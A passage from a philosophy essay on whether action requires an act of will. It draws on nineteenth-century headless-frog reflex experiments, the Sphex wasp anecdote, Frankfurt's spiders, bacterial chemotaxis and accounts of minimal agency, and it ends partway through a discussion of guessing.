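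Pflüger was arguing against the physiologist Marshall Hall, who had explained reflexes without reference to the mind and considered the frog's wiping a good example of a purely mechanical response. Pflüger thought the change of foot ruled this out, because the frog still gets rid of the acid but by different means. If an uninjured frog did that, we would say that it wanted the acid off and chose another way to remove it. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord has a consciousness of its own, separate from the brain's. As Klein points out, this oddly implies that consciousness may be divisible, since a piece of the cord could keep its share after a cut had separated it from the brain.

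Pflüger's most capable ally was the English critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who preferred to speak of sensation and volition. Lewes held that an animal shows it has a will when it chooses between means to an end. If a critic accepted some other behaviour as evidence of will in a healthy frog, Lewes was confident he could produce it in a brainless one. The critic would then have to grant a will to both frogs or deny it to both.

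Lewes had to give up one sign, however. In 1858 he had named spontaneity alongside choice, meaning that an animal acts from an inner impulse and not because something outside sets it off. Frogs without their cerebral hemispheres lack spontaneity. They hop and swim when something touches them, and otherwise they sit still. Lewes later argued that nobody can draw a sharp line between spontaneous and prompted movements. He may have been right, but an animal that does nothing until someone prods it still differs from a healthy frog, and that difference seems relevant to whether it has a will.

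### The path through the spinal cord

The rival explanation relies on the reflex arc, the pathway from a stimulus to a response. The biologist T. H. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, traces it in a man whose spinal cord was severed in the middle of the back in an accident. The man feels nothing in his feet and cannot move his legs, but if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up as vigorously as they did before the injury. The tickling changes the sensory nerves of the skin. This change travels to the spinal cord, enters through the roots at the back, crosses the grey matter, and leaves through the roots at the front along the nerves to the leg muscles, which contract. The response depends on the whole path. Huxley's *Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul* (1870) notes that irritating a frog's foot has no effect once the large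 nerve in its thigh is cut.

A pathway like this can produce more than a twitch. Drawing up the legs requires several muscles to contract in the right order and with the right force. Huxley was willing to call the movement purposive because it takes the feet away from whatever is irritating them.

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze made a similar argument against Pflüger, suggesting that the frog's nervous system had learned its complicated responses while the frog still had a head, so the spinal cord could later produce them without consciousness. But headless frogs also cope with positions they can hardly have practised. If an experimenter lays the frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the frog raises its other leg to the same odd position and wipes at the acid.

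Klein counts this against Lotze, and it is evidence against the claim that the frog is repeating something it learned. But a mechanism can produce a movement for the first time if it uses the current position of the body. Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980), in *The spinal frog takes into account the scheme of its body during the wiping reflex*, found evidence that the spinal cord does this. They cut the frogs' spinal cords off from the brain and put an irritant on a forelimb. The frogs adjusted how they wiped with the hind leg to match where the forelimb was. The cord therefore uses signals about limb position as well as signals from the irritated skin, and a single rule could cover positions the frog has never been in.

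A mechanism could also explain the change of foot. In Huxley's version, the experimenter holds the frog's leg instead of amputating the foot, and the other leg comes across only "by and by". A successful wipe ends the stimulus by removing the acid. If the usual leg cannot reach the spot, the acid keeps irritating the skin, and the excitation may spread through the cord until it triggers the other leg. This process does not require the frog to compare its legs and choose one. This is only a possible explanation, but that is enough to undermine Pflüger's inference from the change of foot to a will.

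The delay also matters for the reflex claim, that a system can be an agent even if its present stimulus fixes its every response. If the other leg moves only because the acid has been there for a while, the response depends partly on what happened a moment ago, so the wiping frog is not a clean example of such a system. A better one is the croaking frog that Huxley takes from the physiologist Friedrich Goltz. This frog, which lacks the front of its brain, croaks every time someone strokes a certain part of its back, and never otherwise. Few people would say the croak shows that the frog has a will.

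### A jar and a warm bath

Goltz also provided the most impressive evidence for Pflüger's side. He inverted a water-filled jar in a larger vessel of water and pushed a blinded frog up through the neck. The frog rose until its nose touched the closed end. When it needed air, it felt about until it found the neck, swam out and came up to breathe. A brainless frog did the same. Lewes (1877), in *The Physical Basis of Mind*, saw in this behaviour an uneasy sensation, a will to find relief, and recognition of the relief when it came.

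Lewes explains in a note that by "brain" he means the cerebral hemispheres unless he says otherwise, so the "brainless" frog in the jar may well have kept the lower parts of its brain. According to Huxley's 1870 summary, a frog without hemispheres can still jump, swim and balance under difficult conditions, although it never does so spontaneously. If the experimenter also removes the optic lobes, it can no longer balance, and without the cerebellum it cannot jump. Klein cites an 1871 report by William Rutherford that a frog still changes feet after a cut below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain. Pflüger's experiment is therefore evidence about the spinal cord, but the escape from the jar may not be.

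Another of Goltz's experiments, however, gives reason to doubt that the frog feels pain. In the 1860s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold*, he slowly heated a water bath containing a frog without a brain, and the frog did not react. An intact frog tries to get out. If the brainless frog wipes off acid because it feels pain and wants the pain to stop, it is strange that it sat still while the water became dangerously hot.

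Lewes also pointed to Goltz's observation that sulphuric acid could still set off a reflex in such a frog. The letter *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* replies that slowly heated water is a very slight stimulus and sulphuric acid, even when dilute, is a very strong one, so a mechanical reflex could easily respond to the acid and not to the heat. The writer had also found that the frog's responses to chemicals weakened or disappeared as the heating continued.

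Goltz's bath shows that the frog's purposes, if it has any, are narrow. An animal that wanted to avoid injury in general would leave hot water as well as wipe off acid. The frog behaves more as if it had a set of responses to particular irritants, and slow heating triggers none of them. This does not prove that the spinal cord feels nothing, since an animal might feel acid but not gradual warmth.

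### Huxley's insensible machine

By 1874 Huxley was certain that the headless frog, which he called a "mere insensible machine", has no purpose and no consciousness. His evidence came mainly from people. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing when someone burns his foot, and he cannot move it when he wants to. Huxley thought that what is true of people is probably true of other vertebrates, so if the man's cord is not conscious, the frog's probably isn't either.

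He admitted that logic could not refute someone who insisted that the lower part of the man's cord had a consciousness of its own but no way to make itself known. The objection has force because the man can report only what reaches his brain, but it matters less for the question of who is acting. Even if Pflüger was right and something in the cord willed the movement, the man did not, since he would say that his legs drew up, not that he drew them up.

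Huxley also claimed that consciousness never affects what any animal does. He compared it to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it. He thought the same was true of people, and that their feeling of willing is only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act. If he was right, no act of will has ever caused an action, and the strong volition claim can be true only if it means that every action contains an act of will.

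The frog gives this conclusion little support. After Huxley's own frogs lost their cerebral hemispheres, they sat still until someone disturbed them and starved unless someone put food in their mouths. They may have lost only some machinery and not a will, but the experiment cannot show that a will would have had no effect. Lewes similarly objects that the cerebrum may contribute to a movement whenever it is present, even if the animal can perform that movement without it.

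William James thought the two sides could argue forever. One side argued that the spinal cord acts intelligently without consciousness, so the brain's intelligence may be just as mechanical. The other argued that the brain is conscious, so the cord may be too. Klein thinks that no experiment settled the question, and that physiologists sided with Huxley because looking for mechanical reflexes led to so much successful research.

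By 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon was telling students in a laboratory manual that "purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements." Klein complains that Cannon offered hardly any argument, but Cannon's sentence claims much less than Huxley did, and the frog supports it. If a fairly simple mechanism can aim a wipe and change feet, then these abilities are weak evidence that the frog has a will, though they are not evidence that it lacks one.

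### Reflexes that follow an instruction

Human reflexes can be as adaptable as the frog's. In the simplest kind of stretch reflex, a sudden pull lengthens a muscle and the muscle contracts against it. In *Spinal stretch reflexes support efficient hand control*, Weiler, Gribble and Pruszynski (2019) pushed people's arms out of position and studied responses so early that they must come from the spinal cord. These responses helped return the hand to where it had been, rather than simply undoing the stretch of each muscle.

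A person can also change some of these quick responses beforehand. Hammond (1956), in *The influence of prior instruction to the subject on an apparently involuntary neuro-muscular response*, told people either to resist or to let go when he suddenly pulled their bent arm straight. The muscle's earliest response was the same in both cases. A slightly later response, still too early for them to have felt the pull and then decided what to do, was strong when they meant to resist and weak or absent when they meant to let go. Physiologists now think this later response runs partly through the brain, so it is not a spinal reflex like the frog's.

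A defender of the strong volition claim could say that the decision to resist was the act of will behind the response. But someone who agrees to resist a pull doesn't know exactly when it will come, so the decision looks more like a plan for later than a volition. The case of the driver who braked for the child is similar, since her intention to drive safely may have prepared her foot to move. If the braking was an action, as it seems to be, she could perform it without a separate act of will.

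Other reflexes happen even when we try to prevent them. Descartes, in a passage that Huxley quotes, observed that we find it hard not to blink when a friend moves his hand quickly towards our eyes, even though we know he is joking. He concluded that the soul does not close the eyes, because they close against its will.

Habit can also prepare a person to respond without deciding to. Lewes experimented on a tired waiter who was snoring in a noisy tavern. He called out "Johnson" and then "Wilson", and the man slept on. When he called "waiter", the man raised his head with a sleepy "yessir". Lewes used the story to argue that people have sensations they are not conscious of.

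### Billy Budd's arm

McGinn rejects the common view that reflexes and actions are opposites. He thinks there are three kinds of action: reflexes such as blinking, reactions such as slamming on the brakes, and spontaneous actions, which no outside event prompts. He places reactions midway between reflexes and ordinary intentional actions, and says people can train themselves not to react but cannot train themselves out of a true reflex. The response to Hammond's pull is hard to place in this scheme because it is as fast as a reflex but changes with an instruction.

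McGinn's best example of a reaction comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Claggart falsely accuses the sailor Billy of mutiny in front of Captain Vere, who asks Billy to answer. Billy has a speech impediment that comes on at such moments, and he cannot speak. His right arm shoots out, and Claggart drops to the deck. Melville compares the speed of the blow to the flash of a cannon at night, and McGinn remarks that Melville describes the arm as if it had no connection with Billy's rational faculties.

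Billy certainly didn't deliberate. But the accusation and his failure to answer it help to explain the blow, and his fist hit the man who had accused him. If someone had knocked his elbow and sent his arm into Claggart's face, the accusation would not have explained the blow. The speed of the blow does not make it a reflex, and it is easier to believe that Billy hit Claggart than that his arm moved on its own.

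McGinn also suggests that even spontaneous actions are reactions, because they respond to desires. An animal that looks for food is responding to its hunger, much as it might respond to something it sees. If this is right, responding to something is compatible with acting. But this doesn't establish the reflex claim. McGinn thinks the connection between desire and action is loose, because an agent can decline to act on a pressing desire. A system can't do this if the stimulus fixes its every response.

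### Whether the eye or the person acts

McGinn counts reflexes as actions because they serve a purpose. The eyelid closes in order to protect the eye, whereas a river does not wear away its banks in order to become wider. Not all of his own examples fit this argument. He says the knee jerk is a side effect of an arrangement that helps people keep their balance. If so, the balancing serves a purpose, but it is unclear what purpose the kick in the doctor's office serves.

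The pupil of the eye is a more serious problem. It narrows in bright light, which reduces the light that enters. This serves a purpose as plainly as a blink does, but it would be strange to tell someone who has just stepped into the sun that they have done something with their pupils. The eye and the nerves that control it seem to do this, rather than the person. Lewes mentions that the pupil still contracts when light falls on an eye removed from a recently killed animal, when there is no living animal left to do it.

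McGinn could accept that the pupil's narrowing is an action and say that the eye is the agent. Hyman similarly allows that a heart acts when it pumps blood. But then showing that a reflex is an action does not show that the person acts. The mathematician William Clifford drew this distinction for blinking in a line that Klein quotes: "it is not you who wink your eye, but your body that does it". McGinn's argument also seems to confuse two meanings of "purpose". The pupil's movement has a function, but it can occur without anyone aiming at anything.

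One could instead ask whether the person can control the movement. People can narrow their pupils on purpose by looking at a lamp, but they directly control only where they look. They can blink whenever they like, and can sometimes hold back a blink. Hammond's participants could change their response to the pull by deciding beforehand to let go. These differences make the response to the pull more plausibly the person's doing than the narrowing of the pupil is. They also suggest that the same movement may be the person's doing on one occasion and not on another.

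Lewes compared a limb cut from the body to a phrase cut from a sentence, which loses its meaning along with its connection to the other words. He was defending sensation in the spinal cord, but the comparison is useful here too. If an uninjured frog with acid on its side sees a snake, it will presumably jump away and leave the acid where it is. If it wipes when there is no snake, the wiping fits into everything else the frog is doing, even if the spinal cord works out the details. In a headless frog the same pathways may produce the same wipe, but nothing remains to hold it back or give something else priority.

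That is a reason, though not a decisive one, to say that the intact frog wipes its side, while in the headless frog only a part of the animal is still working. The headless frog coordinates its legs and aims at a spot on its own skin, which is far more than a pupil does. Wong describes a tradition in physiology that regards actions as flexible, goal-directed behaviour by the whole organism, controlled by the central nervous system, and reflexes as inflexible. The frog's wiping is flexible, and the spinal cord is part of the central nervous system. The wipe clearly fails only the condition that the whole organism must act, which Frankfurt and the philosopher Tyler Burge also stress in their accounts of animal action.

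The weak volition claim is that only a being with the capacity to will can act. If the headless frog acts, this claim is false, unless Pflüger was right that the spinal cord has a will. A defender of the claim can deny that the wiping is an action, but arguing that the frog lacks a will would be circular. They need another reason, and it cannot be that the wiping is aimless or rigid.

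## A wasp, a spider and a bacterium

Someone who thinks that only a whole organism can act may deny that a headless frog acts when it wipes acid off its skin. But they can't deny on those grounds that a healthy wasp or spider acts. If such an animal acts but cannot will, the weak volition claim is false.

### The wasp that kept checking her burrow

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks a burrow with food for her young. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes in alone. Then she comes out, pulls the cricket in, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies away for good. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance but goes in alone again. She repeats this each time someone moves it, and Wooldridge wrote that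 one wasp did so forty times.

Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the story famous. Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. He thought being sphexish was the opposite of what people feel themselves to be. Dennett used the story in *Elbow Room* (1984) to describe a common fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

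Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Wooldridge apparently took the story from a 1931 popular biology book, and he left out an American wasp, mentioned in the same paragraph of that book, that eventually broke the routine.

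George and Elizabeth Peckham studied the American wasp, moving her grasshopper several inches each time she went into her burrow. She repeated the visit four times and then dragged the grasshopper straight in. The next day she dragged it straight in after another four moves, and on the last day after seven. In the 1950s, Walter Teschner got wasps of a related species to repeat the visit only three or four times. Some of them used the trip inside to turn round, so it served a purpose.

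The largest study Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's from 1985. She tested 31 wasps and put the prey in fifteen different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Keijzer concludes that the wasps' behaviour is neither completely fixed nor completely variable.

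Wooldridge's wasp would have been a good test of the reflex claim, because everything she does seems to depend only on what she senses at the moment, but real digger wasps are different. The Peckhams' wasp found her prey in much the same place five times and responded differently the fifth time. Gerard Baerends studied an even clearer example, a species that looks after several burrows at once. A wasp of this species visits a burrow without any prey, and how much food is left and how far the larva has grown affect how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and even the next.

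Even forty repetitions would not show that the wasp wasn't acting. Someone with a compulsion may go back to check the stove forty times, and each time they do check it. O'Brien uses compulsive behaviour to argue that an intentional agent must be able to behave flexibly but need not always do so.

Keijzer suggests that the wasp nevertheless looks like a machine because the experimenter in the story seems to control her completely. He cites an experiment in which moving shapes stopped looking alive once viewers could start the display themselves. If so, the impression that she is mindless comes from the experimenter's role and is weak evidence of what she can do.

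### Who moves the spider's legs?

Frankfurt defined action as purposive movement that an agent guides, and he thought a theory of action should apply to spiders as well as people. In a 1978 paper he compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. The walking spider moves its own legs, while the boy moves the other spider's legs. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out what he inferred from this.

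1. Some things a spider does, and others merely happen to it.
2. The difference between doing and happening is the same in spiders and people.
3. Spiders don't have intentions or deliberate.
4. Intentions therefore cannot explain the difference in spiders.
5. So they cannot explain it in people either.

The argument works equally well if we replace intentions with acts of will. If spiders walk without willing anything, then an act of will is not what makes a person's walking something they do.

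Some spiders may have intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* discusses *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider from the Philippines that hunts spitting spiders. A direct approach would bring it into the other spider's line of fire, so it takes a detour and attacks from behind, which looks like planning. Even if *Portia* does have intentions, Frankfurt's argument holds as long as another spider, such as a garden spider, walks without any.

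The claim that the difference is the same in spiders and people is easier to doubt. A follower of Davidson could say that the spider is active in a simple sense, while people also do things for reasons, which requires beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the standard causal theory is compatible with simpler kinds of agency if it is only a theory of intentional agency. But Frankfurt's comparison does apply to people in one respect. The spider isn't moving its legs when the boy pulls the strings, just as the student isn't raising her arm when her neighbour lifts it. So the argument is convincing about what it takes to do anything at all, but it does not show that intentions are unimportant when people act for reasons.

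Frankfurt still has to explain what it means for a spider to guide its legs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, a walking spider directly controls its legs, and their movements serve to take it from one place to another. If a leg slips into a crack, the spider will presumably shift its weight and go on. But a person's pupils also adjust to light, without the person guiding them. Frankfurt therefore needs a reason to say that the spider itself controls its legs, rather than something inside it. Later philosophers have used his idea to explain habitual and automatic human actions without appealing to mental causes, though *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that their versions have problems too.

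On Tyler Burge's account of primitive agency (2009), an organism acts when its behaviour is coordinated and comes from the organism as a whole, even if it has no intentions and represents nothing. A walking spider coordinates its eight legs with each other and with what it senses, while a pupil narrowing involves much less of the animal.

Burge says that such behaviour comes from an organism's central behavioural capacities. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) asks what "central" could mean. He considers whether the behaviour has to come from a central nervous system or, in a single cell, from the nucleus, and he argues that Burge's account is trivial because no observation could refute it. This is harsh, since definitions cannot usually be refuted by observation. But Pollon has found a gap in the account, because unless we can identify the central capacities independently, saying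 that they produced a movement may only repeat that the organism made it.

The gap doesn't matter for wasps and spiders, which have central nervous systems, but it does for bacteria, which have neither a nervous system nor a nucleus. A bacterium can have central capacities only if having them requires no more than processes throughout the cell working together.

### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several long filaments. When the motors at their bases turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, typically for about a second. Biologists call this a run. When one or more motors reverse, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then starts a new run in a more or less random direction.

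The bacterium cannot turn towards food, but it can change how soon it tumbles. Receptors on its surface detect chemicals such as aspartate, an amino acid. In effect, the cell compares the concentration over the last second or so with that over the few seconds before. If the concentration is rising, the cell is less likely to tumble, so its run tends to last longer. It therefore swims further on average when heading towards the food, and over many runs it drifts that way, a process called chemotaxis.

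The comparison depends on two chemical processes that work at different speeds. When aspartate binds to the receptors, it quickly weakens the signal that makes the motors reverse. A slower change in the receptors then brings the signal back to its usual strength. If the concentration stays the same, the bacterium soon tumbles as often as before, however much aspartate there is. The delay between the two processes gives the bacterium a memory of a few seconds.

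Because of this memory, the present concentration alone does not determine what the bacterium does. The same amount of aspartate may keep it swimming if there was less a moment ago, and make no difference if there was just as much. If we count the rise over the last few seconds as the stimulus, the bacterium is close to a purely reflexive system, though the rise determines only how likely the next tumble is, not when it happens.

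Frankfurt's distinction between doing and happening applies to the bacterium too. Water molecules constantly knock the cell about, so it cannot keep a straight course for more than about ten seconds. This turning happens to the cell, but it is natural to say that the cell swims when its motors drive it forward.

### Conditions for a minimal agent

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) proposed three conditions for "minimal agency", and they think bacteria meet all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their account does not require an agent to represent its goals.

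*Individuality* requires an agent to be a single thing, distinct from its surroundings. A membrane separates the bacterium from the water, and the bacterium continually rebuilds this membrane and its other parts from what it takes in. An observer therefore does not have to draw its boundary arbitrarily, as one might with a puddle or a gust of wind.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires the agent to do something itself, not merely undergo what its surroundings do to it. Aspartate affects the bacterium, but the bacterium also changes its exposure to aspartate by prolonging some runs and cutting others short. It uses its own energy to do this, whereas a dead bacterium in the same water would only drift.

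*Normativity* requires that what the agent does can succeed or fail by the agent's own standard. Barandiaran and colleagues derive this standard from the organism's need to keep itself in existence. Swimming towards food helps a bacterium survive, so swimming away from it is a failure by the bacterium's standard, not just an observer's. *E. coli* can also make something like a mistake when it swims towards some chemicals that resemble food but that it cannot use.

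Both the food gradient and the cell's machinery cause the bacterium's movement. A gradient of aspartate explains where the bacterium ends up, but not why it swims while a speck of dust in the same gradient does not. One might object that the gradient directs the bacterium. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a theory on which goal-directed behaviour has its source in a spatial field outside the thing that behaves, and the gradient looks like such a field. But interactional asymmetry should not require that the surroundings contribute nothing, because then a person who follows a smell to the kitchen would not be acting.

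*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that if natural selection has shaped how an organism responds, the organism does not cause its own behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower does. The paper writes the behaviour as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses and f is the rule that turns this into behaviour. Natural selection, not the organism, explains f.

This seems to confuse two questions. Natural selection explains why bacteria tend to swim for longer when food is increasing, but not why this bacterium is swimming now. Similarly, a coach may be the reason a tennis player has a good backhand, but the player still returns the serve.

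The paper proposes that an organism acts when it has to weigh several goals and selection has not settled the outcome in advance. It offers bacterial chemotaxis as an example, so bacteria can be agents on its account. Pollon also emphasizes competing needs. He thinks the most basic agents move towards the place that is best for them overall, given everything nearby that matters to them. Bacteria combine signals from substances that attract and repel them, so they plausibly meet his standard. But one might doubt that a cell weighs anything when two chemical signals together raise or lower its chance of tumbling.

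The wasp poses a more serious problem for the third condition. She hunts crickets to feed her larvae, so the hunting does nothing to keep her alive and may well shorten her life. Yet dragging a cricket into a burrow is a better example of action than swimming up a gradient. Barandiaran and colleagues could broaden the standard to include reproduction, but then success would no longer mean keeping oneself in existence. It seems enough that the wasp's behaviour serves some purpose of hers. How something comes to have purposes is a further question, which matters for a thermostat, since it has no metabolism.

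### Does an agent have to learn?

Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that nothing can act unless it has learned. Agents need control over what they do, which means the mechanism behind their behaviour has to be their own. Räz thinks they make it their own by trying things and finding out what works. He accepts that newborn babies are therefore not yet agents.

Räz holds that learning takes more than being affected by the past. The bacterium as described here does not meet this standard, because its memory lasts a few seconds and leaves it no better at finding food the next day. Wasps are harder to classify. Baerends's wasps remembered what each burrow needed, but remembering how many caterpillars are left is not the same as getting better at bringing them. The Peckhams' wasp changed her routine within a single session, but she took longer to do so on the last day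 than on the first, so there is little sign that she had learned to change it. Teschner saw something more like learning on a steep, sandy slope. After failing six times to catch her sliding caterpillar at the entrance, a wasp gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

Whether a spider meets the condition depends on what it has learned. A spiderling can walk and spin without practice, and on Räz's view it is not acting when it first does so. That is hard to believe, because a newly hatched spider walking by itself is quite different from one whose legs a boy is pulling with strings.

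Räz is right that a puppet does not own the mechanism that moves it. But a mechanism can belong to an animal in other ways, for example by being part of its body and serving its needs. Learning may be a good test of how much control an animal has, even if it is not the only source of control.

### Does an agent have to have intentions?

On the standard conception of action, only something that can act intentionally is an agent. Davidson thought that intentional action requires beliefs, and that a creature without language cannot have them. If he was right, wasps, spiders, bacteria and even dogs are not intentional agents.

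O'Brien is less strict. She imagines a bee that senses nectar behind a barrier and keeps flying at it, because the information that nectar is near triggers the flight directly. To be an intentional agent, the bee would need something like a desire for nectar, which could lose its force when the bee learned that it could not get the nectar. It would also have to revise its information sensibly and have some independence from the desires its biology gives it. O'Brien thinks a cat can plausibly meet these conditions. In her example, a cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog and retreats to lie in the sun until the dog has gone.

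O'Brien mentions the digger wasp as an animal said to lack this kind of flexibility. But five of Brockmann's wasps gave up searching when they could not find their prey, which is at least a little like what the cat did. This does not show that they had desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kim Sterelny thinks a drive can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as a desire can, and a drive need not represent anything. Portia's detours give it a better claim to intentions than the wasp has, and the bacterium has hardly any claim to them.

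O'Brien favors a narrow category mainly because she doubts that philosophers could say much of interest about a group that includes both insects and adult humans. This may be a good reason not to call insects intentional agents, but it is not a reason to think that they do nothing.

Elisabeth Pacherie's *Agency* (2026), a short book in the Cambridge Elements series, makes a related criticism of the usual approach. Philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, and Pacherie thinks this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agency. Someone who starts from a person with plans and reasons, and takes these away to arrive at a spider, learns only what the spider lacks. They still have to say what the spider is doing when it crosses a crack in the ground. Burge and Barandiaran and colleagues at least try to answer that, even if their answers are incomplete.

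### Steward's settlers

Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, takes a middle position. She thinks that people have a basic idea of an agent that does not involve beliefs, and that many animals fit it. An agent in this sense can move its body or parts of it, has some kind of subjective point of view, and has simple mental states such as wanting, trying and perceiving. It also settles how some of its movements go. Steward means that nothing beforehand makes these movements inevitable, and that they come mainly from the agent and only secondarily from anything that prompts it.

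Steward's example is a cockerel crossing a farmyard. Instinct may determine that he looks for shade or follows the hens, but she thinks it natural to suppose that he decides exactly where to go, and that his route isn't settled until he takes it.

She supports her account with research on infants. In one experiment, twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that they had expected it to take the shortest path. Infants of that age apparently do not attribute beliefs to anyone, so they seem to recognize goals without attributing beliefs. But the circles had no goals, as Steward acknowledges, so the experiment is evidence about how people come to see things as agents, not about which things are agents.

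Steward does not count the paramecium, a single-celled organism larger and more complex than a bacterium, as an agent, though it may look like one under a microscope. She says that a few simple equations govern its movement, so there is nothing left for the paramecium itself to control. The bacterium presumably would not qualify either. Its tumbles are partly random, so the concentration of food does not make any of them inevitable, but a cell does not settle the random events that happen inside it.

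Clarke writes in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that Steward's later book counts spiders, and perhaps earthworms, as agents. Philosophy Now's review reports that she also includes insects and discusses Portia. So she would probably count the wasp as an agent, at least if it has a point of view. But Clarke also notes that, on Steward's theory, nothing could act in a world where the past determines everything that happens.

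This makes too much depend on physics. If physicists proved that the world is deterministic, we would still have as much reason to distinguish the spider that walks from one moved by strings. Steward's paramecium example has a similar problem. Equations that describe the organism's movement may be describing something it does, so they don't show that it does nothing. A better reason to doubt that the paramecium acts is that it can do so little to adjust its behaviour.

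### Choosing between the criteria

These philosophers partly want different things from a concept of agency. O'Brien wants a category that helps with questions about persons, while Pollon wants one that biologists can test and that connects people with simpler organisms. The weak volition claim raises the narrower question of what separates doing something from undergoing it. A criterion for this should distinguish between events in a single creature's life. Having learned something can't be that criterion, because an experienced spider can still dangle from a boy's strings. Intentions work for many human actions, but they leave out the idle movements of a reader's tongue.

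Guidance is a better criterion, especially when combined with Burge's requirement that the whole organism be involved. By this standard, wasps and spiders clearly act, because they coordinate their whole bodies, get round obstacles, and sometimes change their approach or give up. A bacterium is a borderline case because it can adjust little more than how soon it tumbles. Steward compares such boundaries to the one between red and pink, which are different colours even though some shades are not clearly either.

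A defender of the weak volition claim could say that wasps and spiders have wills. They might, if a will is only a creature's cares and desires working together to move it, as Hieronymi thinks, and if they have any cares or desires. But the claim then excludes very little. If a will is instead the ability to step back from every influence, there is no evidence that a wasp has one. The defender would then have to say that the wasp never digs a burrow or catches a cricket, and that these things merely happen to her.

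## Guessing right while believing one knows nothing

A wasp can't tell us whether she decided to go back into her burrow, but people can at least say whether they felt themselves decide. Guessers often report that an answer just came to them. A quiz contestant who blurts out "Lisbon" seems to have done something, even though she never went through the capitals of Europe and picked one.

### An argument from guessing

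Her guess suggests an argument against the strong volition claim, that every action contains or is caused by an act of will. The argument combines ideas from several authors, none of whom gives it in this form.

1. Guessing is something a person does.
2. People often do not choose which answer they guess, because it just comes to mind.
3. If they did not choose the answer, they did not will the guess.
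4. So people can do something without willing it.

Even if this works, it leaves the weak volition claim untouched, because the contestant is able to will things.

"Guessing" covers three events here: the contestant decides to try to answer, a name comes to mind, and she says it aloud. The argument requires something she does without willing it, and none of the three obviously fits.

If there are acts of will, the contestant's decision to guess looks like one. She could have stayed silent, and a wrong answer might have lost her points. A volitionist can say that her guess needs no other act of will. Someone who draws the seven of clubs from a pack did not choose that card, but they did mean to draw one, and nobody would call this an action without will. Similarly, the contestant can will to guess without willing to guess Lisbon, so step 3 is false as it stands.

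Saying the name also seems willed, because she would presumably have kept her sister's name to herself if that had come to mind instead. Someone who blurts out an answer has little time to hold it back, but blurting is much like the driver's braking, and guessing adds nothing new to that case.

The will does seem to be absent when the name comes to mind. But it is doubtful that she does anything at that moment.

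A better example for the argument is a guess that someone neither decides to make nor announces. A man is washing up while a quiz plays in the next room. He hears the question and thinks "Lisbon", though he had no plan to play along and says nothing. This is a guess because he takes Lisbon to be the likeliest answer. If the word had merely crossed his mind, as it might after he saw a travel poster, he would not have guessed. The argument now depends on whether taking an answer to be the likeliest is something he does.

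### Which horse will win?

The quality of a guess depends on more than its probability. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, borrows an example from the philosopher Mattias Skipper. Five horses are about to race. Ajax has a 40% chance of winning, Benji 38%, Cody 18%, Dusty 3% and Ember 1%. "Ajax" is a good guess, and so is "Ajax or Benji". "Ajax or Ember" is a terrible guess, even though it is more likely to be true than "Ajax" alone.

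Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Guessers want to be right, but they also want to be specific, and more specific answers are usually less probable. One simple way to score a guess is to multiply the probability that it is true by a fixed factor for each horse it rules out. A guesser who cares more about being specific uses a larger factor.

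| Guess | Chance of being true | Score with factor 1.5 | Score with factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax | 40% | 2.03 | 6.40 |
| Ajax or Benji | 78% | 2.63 | 6.24 |
| Ajax, Benji or Cody | 96% | 2.16 | 3.84 |
| Ajax or Ember | 41% | 1.38 | 3.28 |

With a factor of 1.5 the best guess is "Ajax or Benji", and with a factor of 2 it is "Ajax". No factor makes "Ajax or Ember" the best guess, because "Ajax or Benji" rules out just as many horses and is more likely to be true. Dorst and Mandelkern state the general rule that a guess should not include one answer and leave out a more probable one.

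They also argue that a good guess depends on the question. In their example, Latif has a 38% chance of choosing Yale for law school and a smaller chance of choosing each of the three other schools. If someone asks where he will go, "Yale" is a reasonable guess. If they ask whether he will go to Yale, the natural guess is that he will not.

Quillien and his colleagues Neil Bramley and Chris Lucas tested such theories by showing people a box of coloured balls and asking which colour someone would draw at random. Participants guessed by clicking on one to four colours. When the box held three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. When it held nine of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the common colour. When it held six balls of one colour, three of another, two of a third and one of the fourth, about half named one colour and half named two.

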